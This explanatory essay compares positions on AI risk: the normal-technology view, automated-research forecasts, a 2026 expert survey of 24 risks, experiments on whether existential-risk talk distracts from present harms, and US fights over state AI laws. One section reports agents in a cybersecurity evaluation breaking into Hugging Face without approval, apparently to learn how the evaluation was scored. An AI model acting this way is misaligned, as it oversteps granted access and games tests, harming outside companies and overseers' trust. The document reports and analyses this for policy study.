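Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society about as profoundly as electricity did, and about as slowly. They separate four stages that forecasters often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations then rearrange their work to take advantage of them. Different factors limit how fast each stage can happen. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

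Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Organisations move even more slowly where mistakes are serious. Failures such as the sepsis tool make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require them to be. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

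If they are right, people will have time to notice problems and respond. They therefore consider discrimination, inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press far more important than an AI takeover. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that their argument is no reason to oppose laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

For possible catastrophes, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A marketer and a criminal can ask an AI model for the same persuasive email, so training the model to refuse won't work well. Email filters and secure browsers protect the victim whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences like these to help against misaligned AI too.

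Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, however, because an attacker can use AI without reorganising a factory. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their confidence about misuse rests instead on defenders being able to use the same tools as attackers. Programs that find security flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and software developers have used them to repair their own products. Kapoor and Narayanan think that trying to keep powerful AI out of dangerous hands would gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable models follow closely behind the best ones.

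Some advocates admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the American government has done little about it, so they want governments to act quickly, at least on cyberattacks. Their argument is weakest on whether governments will pay for the defences. If governments don't, the few months gained by restricting access might be the only protection.

### Would automated AI research break the pattern?

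The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong users, because the most cautious hospitals don't determine how fast AI is adopted. One study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement, and another found that use of AI among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Unlike the working-hours estimate, these figures don't measure how much work AI was doing, but they show that people can start using AI long before their organisation has a plan for it.

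The bigger disagreement is about AI companies themselves. In 2025 the forecasters expected AI to be improving AI within two to ten years, with each generation speeding up work on the next. The companies would be the first to use their own models and would face few of the rules that slow down a hospital. After that, the forecasters expect systems capable enough to help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. The history of electricity would then be a poor guide, because generators were never able to design better generators.

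Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their view does not depend on whether AI can improve itself. In their account, many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so better technical design can't remove them. A new drug still needs trials on patients, and a new economic policy has to be tried on a real economy. They added that a breakthrough in AI should not count against their view, just as users' disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 should not count in its favour. Their position is therefore hard to test with the evidence that usually changes forecasts, such as a model's score in mathematics.

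The forecasters' own method is easier to check. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at leading AI companies worked about twice as fast with AI as without it. He expected the gain over normal speed to double every five months. He thought that once programmers worked 20 times as fast, a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the speed-up, taken from an earlier METR study, was only 4%, which gives about 44 months by the same calculation.

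Kokotajlo and his colleagues checked their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, against events and found that AI had progressed at roughly 70–90% of the pace it predicted. Their predictions about society were less accurate. They had expected China to merge its AI projects into a national effort, but as far as they could tell, it had not. They were most wrong about how much attention the public would pay to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same pattern in predictions Kokotajlo had made in 2021, which were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, and Kokotajlo agreed.

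Each side has been more accurate about the part of the process it studies. METR's November report found that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, which supports the forecasters' claim about AI companies. The economy has behaved more as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument they discuss, found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Neither set of facts shows whether much more capable AI could overcome the limits outside the laboratory. The two teams nonetheless agree on several policies, including protection for whistleblowers.

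The four positions depend on different inputs, so evidence that damages one may leave another untouched.

| Position | What it mainly depends on | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | Tractability, and the moral weight of a duty to people who are being harmed now | Known remedies fail in practice, or a much larger harm proves to be close and preventable |
| Catastrophe first | Probability, and the moral weight of a permanent loss | Research rules out the feared behaviour, or early work proves useless for later systems |
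| Accumulation | The probability that separate harms reinforce one another | Societies recover from repeated AI-related shocks without growing weaker |
| AI as normal technology | Slow timing, and the tractability of resilience | Automated research overcomes outside limits, or governments never build the defences |

### What the agent incidents of 2026 changed

Until recently, people who worried about AI systems breaking out of their limits had to argue mostly from thought experiments and laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

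Researchers had long classified this kind of behaviour as a "long-term" risk. It has now happened with today's systems and affected a real company, so a policy that limits what agents can access could prevent harm this year. The motive is also a modest example of instrumental convergence, since the agents sought access that nobody had approved in pursuit of a limited task.

The incident counts against an argument Narayanan and Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology*, that a badly behaved system would fail in less important settings long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. These agents were still being evaluated when they harmed an outside company. But people discovered and investigated the break-in, which they could hardly have done after the kind of takeover Yudkowsky fears. Anyone who expects extinction still has to explain how agents would get from breaking into a company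 to taking permanent control.

It is also unclear how often such incidents happen. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* names two more that came to light later, one involving the software library RubyGems in May and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It warns that gaps in the reporting rules could let similar incidents go unreported.

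## How do experts and the public rank AI risks?

Most surveys of AI experts measure how dangerous they think AI is as a whole, which doesn't help anyone decide which risks to prioritize. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 separate risks, from discrimination and fraud to misaligned systems and AI-designed weapons. The specialists judged how much harm each risk might do in the five years to late 2030.

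The team used the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion in several anonymous rounds. In September 2025 the experts gave their first answers and could add their reasons. In October they saw a summary of everyone's answers, along with the reasons, and could change their own. They repeated this in November, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the others, and reading other people's reasons can show experts that they have misread a definition.

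For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level seemed. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that worked on the study with the University of Queensland, covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them give an idea of it:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
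|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

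MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* uses the share of points an expert gives to the catastrophic level as that expert's probability of catastrophe. It also calculates a mean severity by numbering the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), multiplying each number by its share of the points, and adding the results. In the paper's example, an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic, so the probability of catastrophe is 5% and the mean severity is 2.55.

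### The five most severe risks

The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. Its figures come from the paper, except the last figure for false information, which comes from the trade publication PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

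| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

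The order within the five means very little. The top and bottom scores differ by 0.05, the same change as if the average expert moved 5 points up one level. The intervals for catastrophe also all overlap.

Some of the categories overlap too. "Weapons and cyberattacks" means people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon would belong in both. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Ranking it against cyberattacks therefore partly compares a cause with one of its possible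 effects.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five still did: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and concentration of power and "inequality and unemployment" at 11% each. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The experts expected mitigations to help most with dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, lowering the estimated chance of catastrophe from each by about 10 percentage points. The estimate fell by 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks, and by 8 points, to 9%, for misalignment. It fell much less for environmental harm, from 17% to 12% according to PPC Land, and for false information, by about 6 points. But false information started lower, so its estimate still nearly halved, while the estimate for environmental harm fell by less than a third.

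These falls don't show that any particular policy works. The researchers kept their description of the mitigations to one sentence because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would steer people's answers. One expert might therefore have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing law. Saeri and colleagues add that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall, so a big drop may be weak evidence of how easy the risk is to reduce.

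The study's experts rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. For most risks, they thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed parts of the economy. They gave most of the responsibility for protecting people to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

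### How much do the percentages mean?

The 21.5% chance of catastrophe covers either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but it is easy to mistake for the chance of a million deaths alone. The summary of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) mentioned the deaths but not the losses. Its headline also said that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, although the scientists were not asked about that.

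The two thresholds describe very different events. Treating a million deaths as equal to $100 billion values each life at $100,000. The scale is also inconsistent between levels, since the top of the "substantial" level equates 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million each. The researchers admit that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

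Losses can also build up to the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe without anything most people would call one. One panellist thought that even with mitigations, governments and companies would struggle to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, a rate that would reach $100 billion in five years. Another, whom PPC Land quotes, calculated that 200 graphic designers losing a year's work at $50,000 each would pass $1 million in damage, even if AI were good for society overall. At the same salary, two million such workers would lose $100 billion. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes the threshold as deliberately high, to push experts beyond familiar concerns such as bias, but the first panellist's estimate suggests that bias could still reach it.

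The researchers told experts to use the highest level that applied, so a risk counted as catastrophic if it crossed any one of ten thresholds. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat risks this large as intolerable (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). They would if the figures meant a 10% chance of a million deaths, but the figures could also mean a 10% chance that AI costs workers $100 billion in wages. That loss would be serious, but regulators don't judge reactors or aircraft on that basis.

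The way experts gave their answers may also have pushed the figures up. Someone with no idea what would happen could put 20 points on every level, which would produce a 20% chance of catastrophe and a mean severity of 3. The highest figure in the study is only slightly above that 20%. The experts' mean severities were near 3.5, so they leaned towards the worse levels rather than spreading their points evenly. But people who are unsure tend to put some points on every level, and 5 is a natural small amount, which may partly explain why no risk fell below 5%.

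An average can also hide wide disagreement. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and a tenth put it at 80%, the average would be almost 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the catastrophic level. The median of 10% for extinction or a similar loss of human power in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 hides disagreement too. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers surveyed answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

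Forecasters with good records usually give lower figures for extreme events than specialists do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, though the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The Delphi researchers say their figures agree with forecasting websites to within a factor of ten. This is a loose check, because it would allow the true figure for dangerous capabilities to be about 2%.

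### Who was on the panel?

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on a fairly broad panel that included bank risk managers, government policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. But 79% of the experts who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and only nine people worked for frontier developers. Some experts volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, a fifth completed the survey. People who are already worried about AI may be more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it.

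Critics have raised similar doubts about earlier surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered complaints that the organisers of one survey of AI researchers had links to effective altruism, a movement that has made existential risk from AI one of its main causes. These links are a reason to check how the organisers worded the questions and who replied, though they don't show that the answers were wrong.

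Another problem with the ranking is that experts scored only the subjects they said they knew. The number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163, with 120 for dangerous capabilities. People often specialise in a danger because it worries them, so we can't tell from the ranking whether environmental harm came out high because it is worse than other risks or because its specialists are more anxious.

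Vasco Grilo raised another objection in a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), an online announcement of the study. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If they barely changed, AI might not have increased the dangers at all, but only become associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything. Answering his question would require a third scenario in which AI made no further progress.

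The researchers explicitly warn against combining the probabilities. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks are far from independent. A single AI-assisted bioweapon attack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and failed governance at once.

All this makes the percentages poor forecasts, but they are more useful for comparing risks. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and concentration of power ranked near the top for both mean severity and the chance of catastrophe. They also ranked near the top when every expert, whatever their specialty, picked up to three risks that concerned them most. The panel finished in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't explain these rankings.

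### How the time horizon and the audience change the order

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 leaders and experts to rate the severity of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two rankings. The risk of misinformation and disinformation ranked 2nd over two years and 4th over ten.

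The two-year list probably understates how important respondents thought AI was. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are separate entries, although AI contributes to both, so the AI entry covers only the remaining harms. The two lists also don't show when to act on each risk, since the response to a ten-year risk may have to begin now if it will take a long time.

A forecast's time frame is easily lost when people repeat the figure. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected to a post in which Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". She argued that no data supports such numbers. But her article restated the claim as one about 2030, which cut the period by more than half. Her objection is reasonable for extinction, which has no past cases to count, but weaker for risks like cybercrime, where estimates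 can start from existing losses.

Pollsters usually ask the public how concerned they are about AI risks and seldom ask for probabilities. The public's answers can differ sharply from those of experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compares an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults with a survey that put similar questions to about 1,000 AI experts that year. It found that 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. The groups were much closer on inaccurate information (66% of the public and 70% of the experts) and equally concerned about biased decisions (55%).

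The gap between experts and the public over jobs may depend partly on which experts are surveyed and how the risk is defined. The Delphi panel put "inequality and unemployment" among the five risks that would stay above 10% even with mitigations. Pew looked for people with expertise in AI, while the Delphi team looked for people who work on its risks, and the Delphi category covers inequality as well as lost jobs. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments were more worried about present harms than about existential risk.

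### Why "most likely", "most worrying" and "most urgent" give different orders

The same expert can put the same two risks in a different order depending on the question. Suppose someone divides their 100 points like this:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A type of online fraud | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| An AI-assisted pandemic | 60 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

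The fraud is more likely than the pandemic to cause at least substantial harm (90% against 35%), and its mean severity is higher (3.0 against 2.25). But only the pandemic could be catastrophic. Its 20% chance of causing more than a million deaths amounts to over 200,000 expected deaths, far more harm than the fraud could do.

A higher mean severity does not necessarily mean greater expected harm, because the mean treats every step up the severity scale as equal. Going from negligible to minor harm counts as much as going from severe to catastrophic, although the second step may add hundreds of thousands of deaths. In a mild example from the Delphi results, false information made the top five for mean severity with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, while environmental harm and misalignment, at about 17% each, did not.

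Asking experts which risks worry them most captures factors that the severity scale leaves out. When the Delphi experts picked their top concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% concentration of power and 22.1% disinformation. No risk came close to a majority. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 8th as a concern but only 20th for severity. The experts may have been reacting to the news, which would be a reason to trust the scale over their worries. Or they may have cared about a kind of harm that deaths and dollars measure badly, which would be a reason to improve the scale.

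The researchers did not ask the panel which risk was most urgent, although Burnham used that word in her headline. They could have measured the effect of delay by asking how likely a catastrophe would be if the mitigations began in 2028 instead of 2026. If experts thought a two-year delay would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack and almost nothing to the chance of catastrophic environmental harm, cyberattacks would be more urgent, even though the estimate with mitigations is 12% for both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work or what those measures would cost.

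People who rank these risks differently can also agree on what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher who fears cyberattacks and one who fears mass unemployment could both have given that answer.

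## Does concern about one AI risk crowd out concern about another?

The distraction hypothesis holds that concern about existential risk crowds out concern about present harms, because people can worry about only so many things, foundations have fixed budgets, and legislatures have limited time. In July 2023, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up concentrating on the same problem. That October, Joy Buolamwini, who had tested face-analysis software for bias, warned that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

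Limited attention alone doesn't prove that concern about one AI risk crowds out concern about another, because the attention could come from an issue unrelated to AI. Suppose a legislative committee has time for ten bills a year, and one of them is about biased hiring software. A warning about AI-designed weapons might lead the committee to replace that bill with one on weapons, as the crowding-out hypothesis predicts. But the committee might also keep the hiring bill and drop one on road tolls. The warning could even make members more suspicious of hiring software.

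### What frightening headlines do to people's opinions

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the hypothesis on individuals. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome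 was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate risks was much less consistent:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
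|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they were testing many hypotheses, all registered in advance. They tested 27 in the second experiment alone, enough for one or two effects to appear by chance.

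The distraction hypothesis predicts a fall like the one of 0.42 points, which missed the usual threshold for statistical significance by a thousandth. The third experiment was larger and found a slight rise instead. Based on its published figures, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely. But it wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and everyone rated every outcome, whereas people in the earlier experiments rated one outcome of each kind. A small distraction effect remains possible.

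Zvi Mowshowitz called the findings "rather definitive" and thought the existential headlines had clearly increased concern about immediate risks too. The first experiment supports the claim about immediate risks, but the increases in the third were too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

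A bigger limitation is that a participant can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, while a minister has to divide limited time between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked ranking questions in their first two experiments, but their published test of the hypothesis relies on the ratings. They measured the effect of reading five headlines once, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage.

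Their article doesn't report whether news about present harms makes people less concerned about extinction, though it could have, because one group read only about immediate risks. Some safety researchers worry about this kind of distraction because a government might fix a model's visible faults and conclude that the model was safe.

### Which warnings make people want to act?

A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), made people choose between risks. It surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which warnings about AI might lead them to sign a petition or contact a representative. Most of the team came from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI risk, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

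The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came only fourth.

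Such unpersuasive warnings seem unlikely to distract the public from concerns about jobs and children. But three messages are a small sample of a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a better-written warning about extinction might have scored higher. The test also didn't include legislators, who may respond more to a Nobel laureate's warning than to a slogan.

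Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce existential risk, and conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They expect public concern about these issues to create demand for rules that would also reduce existential risk. Their survey supports the first step of that plan, but it doesn't show that someone who signs a petition about lost jobs will go on to support limits on what the most capable models can do.

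### Where the money and attention went

Funders could move their money elsewhere even if people's opinions stayed the same. At the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself closer to the safety group, looked for signs of this. He compared the months before and after the pause letter and the extinction statement, which had put existential risk in the news that spring.

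One of his tests used Google searches. In his statistical model, searches for a present harm, or for a person or organisation working on one, depended on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other causes that he assumed were independent of one another. For most topics he couldn't distinguish the effect of interest in existential risk from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied, searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

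Grunewald admitted that the model was wrong and that the evidence was weak. A new chatbot could easily make people search for both extinction and copyright in the same week, without either interest causing the other. He also found that prominent ethics researchers seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during the surge of coverage, though more followers don't necessarily bring influence.

The grants are more informative. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

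These figures make a collapse in the ethics group's funding implausible, at least in 2023, but the funding could still have grown more slowly than it would have otherwise. Grunewald's table covered only two foundations. Foundations can also take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have made some of its decisions before the surge in coverage. The question was still open in September 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concluded that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction among individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

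The safety group has spent some money on campaigns about present harms. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, launched an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, the campaign targeted voters in five states where, the institute said, people were already feeling AI's economic effects.

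The amount of public attention to AI also isn't fixed. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans and Europeans surveyed in June 2025 ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the warnings about extinction and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. By November 2026, more than half of American voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The polls asked different questions, but they suggest that AI has been gaining attention from other issues, so attention to one AI risk is less likely to come at the expense of another.

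### Have the two groups helped each other in politics?

Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction hypothesis. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered individuals separately from the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that neither had been distracted. He argued that the ethics and safety groups had benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate. He gave President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as an early example of this benefit.

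Mowshowitz argued the reverse, that "ethics" concerns had damaged the case for dealing with existential risk, because the Trump administration and many members of Congress had come to dislike the word "safety". He thought these people would often engage with the arguments about existential risk once someone could explain them, but that it had become difficult to get them to listen.

Biden's executive order fits Narayanan's account well. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Buolamwini, who had warned about legislative attention that same month, called it "quite comprehensive". But an executive order can cover more risks by being longer, so it is an easy test of that account.

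Time at an international summit is scarcer. Britain held its AI Safety Summit a few days after the order. Three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international and national processes were better suited to those subjects. Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out, but considered the order stronger evidence against it.

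The order's later history gives Mowshowitz some support. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, ending the reporting requirement for large models along with the provisions on bias.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 dealt only with catastrophic risk. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties and similarly severe damage. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the youth-led group Encode, but also the Californian arm of the Economic Security Project, which works mainly on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it too. The legislature passed the bill despite opposition from much of the technology industry, but Governor Gavin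 Newsom vetoed it that September.

SB 1047 did not stop California from passing laws on present AI harms. Newsom signed several such bills the same month he vetoed SB 1047, including one on digital replicas of dead performers and one requiring developers to describe their training data. A bill against discrimination by automated decision tools failed that year, but an earlier version had already failed in 2023, before SB 1047 existed.

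California's SB 1047 left out present harms, and Governor Newsom still vetoed it. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

### The fight over state AI laws

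Since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. It is a harder test of Narayanan's view than Biden's order, because Congress could offer one group the law it wants in exchange for the other group's protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) follows most of the attempts:

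| Date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | A similar ban in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and denying some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones | Trump signed it, but an order is not a statute |
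| June 2026 | The Great American AI Act, a draft that would block state laws on developing AI models for three years | Its sponsors narrowed it |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it in November |

Opposition to the 2025 moratorium went well beyond people who study AI. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* counts among the opponents more than 140 civil society groups, dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general, and the far-right House Freedom Caucus. The day before the vote, the Future of Life Institute joined the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, in asking the Senate to remove the moratorium.

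Safety groups often cited present harms when they argued against the proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws. Encode had sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, yet in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* it warned about deepfake pornography and fraud against the elderly. Concern about children and fraud helped defeat the moratorium, which left states free to pass laws on catastrophic risk. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the vote, and New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes these state measures as an inspiration for a possible federal law.

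The groups also combined the two kinds of risk in a single argument. In late 2025 more than 250 organisations warned Congress that banning state AI laws could lead to unfair rents and civil rights violations, as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*).

The June 2026 draft was much more tempting to the safety group. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety rules. States would have lost their power over how companies develop AI but kept their power over how people use it. If safety groups cared only about catastrophe, some of them should have liked this deal.

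The main safety groups that commented rejected the draft bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that state laws did far more for child safety and consumers. Both groups also had their own reason to object, because the bill would have replaced the catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois, so their refusal doesn't prove that they would give up a law they wanted in order to protect someone else's.

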